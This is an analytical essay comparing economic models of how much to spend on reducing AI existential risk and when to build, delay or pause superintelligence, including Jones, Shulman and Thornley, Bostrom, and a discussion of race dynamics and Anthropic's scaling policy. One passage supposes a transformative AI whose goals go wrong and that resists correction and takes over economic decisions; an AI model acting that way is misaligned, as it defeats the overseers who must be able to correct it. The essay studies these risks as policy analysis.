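Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. US government agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million for each life saved on average (the "value of a statistical life"). On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person, about $85,000.

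That is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes.

### The three factors

In Jones's model, a society spends a share *s* of its GDP on mitigation every year until the danger arrives. AI then either kills everyone or doesn't, and the danger is over. At the best budget,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

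Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of ordinary consumption. The equation holds because, at the best budget, the last dollar does as much good lowering the risk as it would if people spent it on themselves.

For a quick estimate, Jones multiplies an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years, and gets 1.8%. But the factors change as spending rises. There is less risk left to remove, and each extra dollar removes less of it. He therefore assumes a specific relationship between money and risk:

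remaining risk = *p* × (1 − *φ* + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^(*T* × *s*)).

Here *p* is the baseline risk, *φ* is the share of it that spending could ever remove, *ξ* is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove, and *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives.

| | Baseline value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no mitigation (*p*) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (*φ*) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
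| Fraction of that share removed by a year's GDP (*ξ*) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives (*T*) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones also reduces the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 120, because a 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives, and because people discount the future.

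### What the model recommends

| Change from the baseline | Best budget, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| People also care about one future generation as large as their own | 29.5% |

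The best budget is largest when mitigation is moderately effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than if it would remove 50%, because society can remove most of that risk for less money.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each value at random from its range. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. Fewer than 2% fell in between, so the best budget was almost always either zero or very large. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of simulations with no spending fell to 12.8%.

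Jones gave the same figures in slides from August 2025, and the abstract of his later chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. He told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the right number but that it "is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

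The baseline budget, however, looks far too large for what it buys. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. By Jones's figures, removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only 1.2 years of GDP, and this budget removes a third of it, worth 0.4 years. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the draft. The formula counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but compares the benefit with the cost of a single year.

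Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on the baseline budget as dividing the risk by ten. At a 1% risk, the first dollar then buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. By a rough estimate, the best budget would be zero in five in six of the simulations, instead of one in three. If the risk could be as high as 10%, it would be zero in about half of them.

Jones's broader conclusion could still hold. He chose 1% to be cautious, and the survey of AI researchers he cites has a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In the corrected model, optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at 10%. But the researchers' estimates weren't limited to the next ten years. With the correction, large spending is justified only if the risk is well above 1% or mitigation works better than Jones assumed.

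### When is the answer nothing?

Society should spend something if the first dollar is worth more as protection than as consumption. Jones notes that his model recommends nothing at a 0.1% risk, or if mitigation is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline. He doesn't calculate the exact threshold, but it follows from setting spending to zero in his condition for the best budget:

*p* = 1 / (*T* × *k* × *φ* × *V*).

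*V* is the reduced value of life, 120 years of consumption, and *k* is −ln(1 − *ξ*), which measures how quickly the first dollars remove risk. In the baseline, *k* is about 0.69, so the threshold is 1 / (10 × 0.69 × 0.5 × 120), or about 0.24%. Counting all ten years of cost removes *T* from the formula and raises the threshold to about 2.4%. The next table gives both thresholds for different levels of effectiveness.

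| Fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | Threshold in Jones's draft | Threshold with ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 1% | 17% | None |

In the bottom right-hand cell, spending isn't worthwhile even if catastrophe is certain. Spending a year's GDP would only reduce the risk from 100% to 99.5%, and people would rather keep the money.

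Cutting effectiveness from 50% to 1% raises the threshold about seventyfold, whichever way the cost is counted, but does not affect the baseline risk. Two governments could therefore agree that the risk is 5%, and one could rightly spend 8.3% of its GDP while the other spent nothing because it had found that its spending would achieve very little.

### Whether to spend, and how much

A government that believes mitigation is moderately effective can settle whether to spend without settling the risk very precisely. With *φ* and *ξ* both at 50%, the model recommends these budgets:

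| Best budget, as a share of GDP each year | Risk in Jones's draft | Risk with ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Up to 0.24% | Up to 2.4% |
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

Suppose the published estimates of p(doom) all referred to the next ten years. With the full cost counted, the sceptics' 0.12% would call for no spending. Carlsmith's original 5% would call for 8.3% of GDP, Musk's 20% for 23.2%, and Yampolskiy's near-certainty for about 40%. Every estimate from Carlsmith's upwards would call for some spending, but the amounts would differ almost fivefold. That difference would matter a great deal to a finance minister, but not to somebody deciding whether to set up a safety programme at all.

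These estimates can disagree if the spending is less effective, though. If a year's GDP removes only 10% of the removable risk, the threshold is about 16%, and Carlsmith's estimate no longer justifies any spending, while Musk's still does. A wide range of risk estimates gives the same yes-or-no answer, but where that range lies depends on effectiveness.

### Is longtermism needed?

Longtermists are people particularly concerned with making humanity's distant future go well. Many of them argue for reducing existential risk on the grounds that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments don't need this premise. (This is the same Shulman who asked for better risk estimates, and the same Thornley who wrote about the mugger.)

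Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument would justify too much. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. Shulman and Thornley instead apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

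"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade if the risk is constant. For an American alive today, that means about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

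They then propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go to defence against pandemics, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety research and governance might need up to $10 billion. Their cautious assumption is that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

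- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so a reduction of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the test even if the government counts only people alive now, who would receive about 80% of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

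These three steps don't use the baseline risk. It matters only because it limits how much risk a package can remove, and because a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is easier to believe from 1.85% than from 0.11%. The premise that could reverse the conclusion is how much risk the package removes. With the cautious values, $400 billion is worth spending if it removes at least 0.06 points, and with the more generous ones, 0.025 points is enough.

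The bar is much lower for the AI measures alone. By the same arithmetic, they would repay $10 billion if they lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% AI risk over a century is about 1% over a decade, so they would have to remove only about one seven-hundredth of that risk. If the risk over the decade were 0.01%, they would have to remove 15% of it, which is much harder to believe.

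Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They argue that governments currently spend so little that cheap, effective measures are still available, and that cost-benefit analysis would already justify funding them. Later measures also achieve less because earlier ones have removed some of the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other then removes only 0.25.

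The main exception is refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. They would save few people alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for them. If the average American were willing to contribute $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

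Whether longtermism changes the decision again depends on how well mitigation works. If it works as well as Shulman and Thornley expect, the interests of living people are enough to justify spending. In Jones's baseline, those interests don't justify any spending at a 1% risk once all ten years of cost are counted. But if people care about even one future generation, the risk needed to justify spending falls below 1%, so some spending becomes worthwhile. Anyone counting all later generations would also have to answer Thorstad's question about whether the danger will pass.

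### How much would people pay to remove a tiny risk?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much a benevolent planner acting for humanity would pay. They consider a transformative AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that takes over the main decisions in the economy. If it has the right goals and keeps them, people enjoy extremely fast economic growth. People die at once if its goals are wrong from the start, and later if its goals go wrong and it resists correction.

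With growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because the model assumes that consumption doubles every two or three years. People who gave up 87.5% of it would live as they would have about seven years earlier without the sacrifice, and they would soon be richer than anyone is now.

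In another case, the AI has a 1% chance of having the wrong goals from the start and, if it doesn't, a 1% chance of going wrong after 50 years, for a total risk of about 2%. The planner would pay about a quarter of consumption to remove this risk, and at least 10% under every combination of growth and discount rates that Growiec and Prettner tried. They conclude that society's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", and that even the computer scientist Yann LeCun's very low p(doom) would justify paying 10% of consumption.

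The comparison with LeCun is misleading. Growiec and Prettner put his estimate at less than 0.01%, and to reproduce it they assume a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over. But they calculate the planner's payment from the moment of takeover, when both events have already happened and the risk is 2%, about 200 times higher. Someone facing a 0.01% risk would pay closer to 0.1% of consumption.

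These payments are also for removing the risk completely, so they are an upper limit on what a society should spend. A planner who would pay a quarter of all consumption for certain safety should still pay nothing for a programme that doesn't work, so we can't conclude from the size of the payment alone that society is underinvesting.

The results depend heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. For the payments above, Growiec and Prettner assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Most of the evidence they cite suggests that the value falls faster than this. Growth can then add only a limited amount of welfare, and the planner would give up almost everything to avoid extinction. The assumption matters even more when the planner can refuse to build the AI. With the same growth and discount rates, the highest acceptable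 risk of immediate extinction is 45% if each doubling is worth the same, 0.28% under the assumption they consider realistic, and about 0.001% under the most cautious one they try. Changing the assumption does not alter the risk itself. Jones found a similar sensitivity in a 2024 model of whether to use AI or stop.

### What is the evidence on effectiveness?

Jones reaches conclusions similar to Shulman and Thornley's, but with very different assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package costs about 1.3% of one year's US GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure for the reduction is more than 20 times as large, and their preferred figure is over 100 times as large. Their package covers three dangers and Jones's model covers only one, but that difference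 can't account for most of the gap.

Both sets of figures are judgements. Jones describes his lowest value for effectiveness as plausible, and his simulations assume that spending a year's GDP could eliminate anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk, which amounts to saying that he doesn't know. He ends his August slides by asking which strategies would work, and suggests slowing down to invest in safety research, or building AI only for narrow purposes such as medicine. Shulman and Thornley claim that if there were a huge number of worlds that resembled ours as far as anyone can tell, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar and admit that they don't have the space to defend the claim fully.

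Cost-benefit estimates for pandemics can rely partly on experience. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures are expected to cost. The size of the reduction is still a judgement, but it starts from an observed frequency, and no comparable frequency exists for AI takeovers.

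Experts in the Delphi study put far fewer AI risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe under "pragmatic mitigations" than under business as usual. If they are right, mitigation is quite effective, at least against disasters much smaller than extinction. But setting a budget also requires knowing how much the mitigations cost, because effectiveness in Jones's sense is risk removed per unit of money.

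Jones presented his paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) meeting in July 2025, where the discussant was Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari called the paper "admirably bold" and agreed that economists shouldn't abandon an important problem for lack of data. But he put two question marks over the 0.01 that Jones used for effectiveness in the quick estimate. He pointed out that the deaths in the pandemic were plain to see and the costs of preventing them were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what society would be buying.

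Several of his other objections concern the risk and how to respond to it. A survey's wording and its respondents' overconfidence can distort the answers. A society might dislike not knowing the probability, in addition to disliking the danger, and so choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate. Jones's society sets its budget once, while a real one can learn about the danger as AI develops and adjust its spending.

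Lashkari also doubted that anyone can separate spending on mitigation from decisions about AI development. Total investment in AI was then about 1% of US GDP, so a mitigation budget of 15.8% would have been about sixteen times that investment. Safety research could hardly absorb that much. Most of the measures in a well-known list of proposals by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers would affect how AI develops, whereas mitigation in Jones's model uses up income without changing its growth. A rule that slowed AI down might cost the government very little and still delay new medicines and economic growth for everyone, a loss that would not appear in the budget.

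## What decides between building, delaying and racing?

Slowing AI down postpones its benefits as well as its dangers. The best pace therefore depends on how much richer AI would make people, whether it would lengthen their lives, how fast safety work is progressing, and what competitors will do. Any of these premises can change the best action even if the probability of catastrophe stays the same.

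### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, asks how long a society should use a technology that makes everyone richer and might kill everyone. (His later model of safety spending leaves this choice out.) For each year the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate *g* and humanity faces a chance *δ* of extinction. Society picks the number of years, *T*. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the danger come at once, and the survivors enjoy the new level of consumption for ever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

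e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*), with *c* = *c*₀ × e^(*gT*).

Here *c*₀ is consumption today, and *u*(*c*) is the welfare a person gets from a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best *T*.

One more year of use brings a chance *δ* of losing *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by a fraction *g*, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption. Society should carry on until the two are equal:

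*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year.

If growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year, the right side is 10, which is more than 6, so society should switch the AI on. If the risk is 2% a year, the right side is 5, so society should never switch it on. The threshold is a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up" and says our uncertainty surely includes both. In this respect, his model supports the people who want better risk estimates.

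But the risk doesn't settle when to stop. As people get richer, each extra dollar adds less to their welfare, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. How quickly this happens depends on a number called relative risk aversion. When it is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When it is 2 or more, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. These are Jones's results for a risk of 1% a year:

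| Relative risk aversion | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

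Two people who agree that the AI carries a 1% risk each year could thus choose running times that differ by a factor of nine. With log utility and a 2% risk, raising the growth rate from 10% to 13% also changes the answer, from never running the AI to running it for nearly four years.

Income also affects how much risk a person should accept. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain and should be more willing to gamble. With risk aversion of 2, his formula implies that someone who consumes half the US average should accept up to a 4% annual risk in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about 0.8%.

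Jones finds risk aversion values of 1 or less unappealing, because a society with such preferences would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. However, Lashkari inferred risk aversion of about 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how the value of life rises with income. At 0.5, the value of a year of life would fall from 6 towards 2 as people got richer. Society should then never switch the AI off, at either a 1% or a 2% annual risk, even though running it for ever would make extinction certain. The studies compare incomes people actually have, so they are weak evidence about what unlimited wealth would be worth, but they make it harder to treat 2 or 3 as the safe default.

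### If AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or, in the extreme case, becomes infinite immediately. The death rate either stays the same or halves, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

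| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk is only about two percentage points higher with infinite wealth than with 10% growth, because welfare is already close to its ceiling. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk sixfold. Extra years of life are measured in the same units as the years that extinction would take away, so the ceiling doesn't reduce their value. A company and a regulator could agree on the risk and the growth but still disagree about whether to proceed, because only one of them expects AI to cure cancer.

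Jones finds that caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk only if AI leaves death rates unchanged. In that case, with infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would benefit from longer lives.

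That last result depends on a premise about medicine. Jones compares AI with a world where 1% of people die every year forever. If ordinary research would halve the death rate within a century anyway, AI would only bring that gain sooner, and a society that hardly discounted the future should risk far less for it.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He recognises that many people think extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower the acceptable risks. Lashkari raised the same doubt about the later spending model.

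Both models also leave out the possibility that society could make the AI safer by waiting, an omission that Jones acknowledges. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that some pauses are worthwhile.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mainly asks how long to wait before launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans. He introduced many people to the idea that such an AI could be an existential risk. In this paper, he compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

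He counts only the interests of people who are alive now and leaves future generations for another paper. Without superintelligence, he assumes that they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching today and never launching, a launch increases life expectancy when

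(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

or when the risk is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold is 33%. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases.

Most people would rather wait for a safer AI than choose between now and never. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of a catastrophic launch starts at *p*₀, and safety work reduces it at a steady rate *r*. Waiting makes sense for as long as it prevents more deaths from AI than it allows from everything else. Bostrom calculates that the best time to launch is

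*t* = (1/*r*) × ln( *p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ).

Putting this time back into the formula for the risk gives the risk at the moment of launch:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The starting risk *p*₀ cancels out, so the risk people should finally accept depends only on death rates and the speed of safety progress. The starting risk still determines how long they should wait. If it is already below the acceptable level, they should launch immediately. In the table, the waits are Bostrom's and the second column is calculated from the formula.

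| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

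If safety work halves the risk every year, somebody who puts the initial risk at 80% should wait only about eight months longer than somebody who puts it at 50%. But people who agree on 50% could reasonably choose anything from an immediate launch to a wait of more than nine years, depending on how fast they think safety work is progressing. The longest waits come from intermediate rates of progress, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary when it is very fast.

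The decision also depends on how people value their future years. If safety work achieves nothing and people discount the future by 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as it is now, the highest acceptable risk rises to 72%. If the risk instead starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, and the better quality of life then shortens it to 6.7. Bostrom also allows for people caring less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth, which lengthens the wait to 8.4 years.

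### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors, and to slow down again after they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away. Safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, by 70% a year for the first few months after AGI exists, by 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause between having AGI and launching it is then about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

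If people can also speed up the development of AGI, then in both of those cases they should build it at once, spend 1.3 years making it safer, and launch it 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, highlighted the same point in his newsletter, writing that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). The advice to hurry depends heavily on the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, and Bostrom chose the size and length of that burst himself.

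A medical breakthrough could lengthen the best pause without changing anything about AI. Suppose AGI is available today, its risk is 50%, and the best pause is 1.3 years. If medical advances made without AI cut death rates to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the simple formula gives a wait of about four months for somebody with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for somebody with 60. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch. He rejects the opposing view that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. In a survey of hospital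 patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom says that his models don't imply any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the date. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again. It might drive the work to secret or military projects, or require enforcement so powerful that governments become more totalitarian. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. The models leave out all these dangers, as well as the possible benefits of calling for a pause, such as more money for safety research.

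### Whose interests count?

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, readers argued mostly about his decision to count only the people alive now. Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as a vague argument for going faster, which Bostrom thought plausible. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse counting only people alive now as a complete view, but that it was worth working out because it could be part of a better one.

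Another reader thought that the assumption settled the answer in advance, because if only living people matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, they should gamble almost everything on AI. The reader added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. Others defended Bostrom's choice as closer to how people behave, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The critic answered that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive could live out a happy life.

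A small change to the model shows how much depends on this dispute. Suppose humanity would survive without superintelligence, and each living person values that survival as much as *W* extra years of their own life. The choice between launching now and never launching then has a threshold of

1,360 / (1,400 + *W*).

The highest acceptable risk is Bostrom's 97% if *W* is zero, 49% if *W* is 1,400 years, 12% if it is 10,000 years, and 1.3% if it is 100,000 years. Someone could therefore accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about medicine and still refuse a launch with a 5% risk. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work, which did count future generations, found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

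Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as mostly favouring a rush, and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". He is 58 and writes that an AI apocalypse could kill him before he turns 65. On Bostrom's model, a man of his age has more reason than the average person to want an early launch, but he doesn't want one. The model describes what would serve a person's interest in a long life under certain assumptions, which can differ from what that person wants.

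### If we stop, will somebody else build it?

Jones and Bostrom mostly write as if one decision-maker could choose the date. A company or country with rivals can decide only what it does itself. Suppose it can build a dangerous AI or stop, a rival will build one with probability *q* if it stops, and nothing matters except avoiding a catastrophe. Stopping is better when

*q* × rival's risk < own risk.

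If its own AI has a 10% risk and the rival's would have a 15% risk, the threshold for *q* is 10/15, or two-thirds.

| | Own risk 10%, rival's risk 15% | Own risk 1%, rival's risk 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 10% | 1% |
| Stop, if *q* is 50% | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| Stop, if *q* is 90% | 13.5% | 1.35% |

The threshold is the same in both columns because it depends only on the ratio between the two risks. Dividing everybody's p(doom) by ten wouldn't change what the company should do, although it would make a wrong choice a tenth as harmful. If the rival is no more dangerous than the company, stopping is better at any *q* below 100%. The argument for building therefore requires both that somebody else probably will build and that they would do it noticeably less safely, and every developer finds it easy to believe that it is the safer one.

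Here *q* is the probability that *anyone* else builds. If five independent rivals each have a 30% chance of going ahead, *q* is 83%. So a company can think that no particular competitor is likely to replace it and still conclude that stopping is useless.

The inequality leaves out several things that can reverse its conclusion. It assumes that a company that builds first prevents its rival from building at all. If the rival might build anyway, the company has to add that danger to its own. Suppose the company's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival's 15%, and the rival has a 90% chance of building if the company stops and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The total risk is then 13.5% if the company stops and 15.4% if it builds, so it should stop. Before relying on the inequality, the company would need a good reason to think that building first will keep the rival from building.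 Growiec and Prettner expect one AI eventually to dominate the others, because software is easy to copy and may be able to improve itself. Even if they are right, this may not happen soon enough to prevent a second dangerous launch.

Stopping may also change how the rival behaves. If it gives the rival time to be careful and the rival's risk falls from 15% to 11%, stopping becomes slightly better even when *q* is 90%. If it makes a treaty possible and *q* falls to 60%, stopping is clearly better. But a rival that sees a chance to take the lead may hurry instead. Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause could intensify competition by drawing attention to the technology's importance, and that countries might cheat on an agreement. Building affects rivals too. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition can force a firm to hand decisions to AI even if it would prefer to keep people in charge,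 because less cautious competitors would be faster and cheaper.

The level of risk matters again if the company cares about anything besides catastrophe. Suppose it considers a rival's victory as bad as an extra 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk, because the rival might use a perfectly obedient AI to oppress people. The threshold for *q* is then 10/(15 + 5), or 50%, in the first column of the table, and 1/(1.5 + 5), or about 15%, in the second. A lower p(doom) now makes racing more attractive, as Shulman argued. Counting the benefits lost through delay also favors building when the risk is lower. If delaying new medicines is as bad as half a percentage point of risk, a company that puts *q* at 50% should stop when the risks are 10% and 15%, because stopping removes 2.5 points, but build when they are 1% and 1.5%, because stopping removes only 0.25.

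Instead of stopping or racing, a developer that is ahead can use some of its lead for extra precautions and still launch first, so *q* stays close to zero while the lead lasts. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading developers are at most a few months apart and that it is unclear who is ahead.

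### Anthropic's premise about its rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. In an earlier version, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

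That condition is a premise about rivals. A company with a long lead can pause without letting anybody else launch first, but a company without one has to assume that *q* is high. If it treats *q* as 100%, the inequality implies that it should continue whenever its own system is safer than the rival's, even if the two risks are 60% and 90%. If Bostrom is right about how close the developers are, the condition for pausing will rarely hold.

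The critic quoted by Mowshowitz complained that the policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The critic has a point, because a company that promises to stop at a certain level of danger gives its rivals some reason to believe that they could stop too. The simple inequality leaves out this effect. If each company instead announces that it will continue whenever the others are close behind, each raises the others' *q*. But a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, and the new policy didn't stop Anthropic from delaying the training of its next model.

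In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. A company can let evaluators in without giving up much of its competitive position, but the other two steps require its competitors to take part. Those two steps matter because they could lower *q* for everyone. In his second essay, Amodei's claim that stopping was infeasible was about *q*, while his claim that it was undesirable, partly because he thought AI could be built safely, was about his own company's risk.

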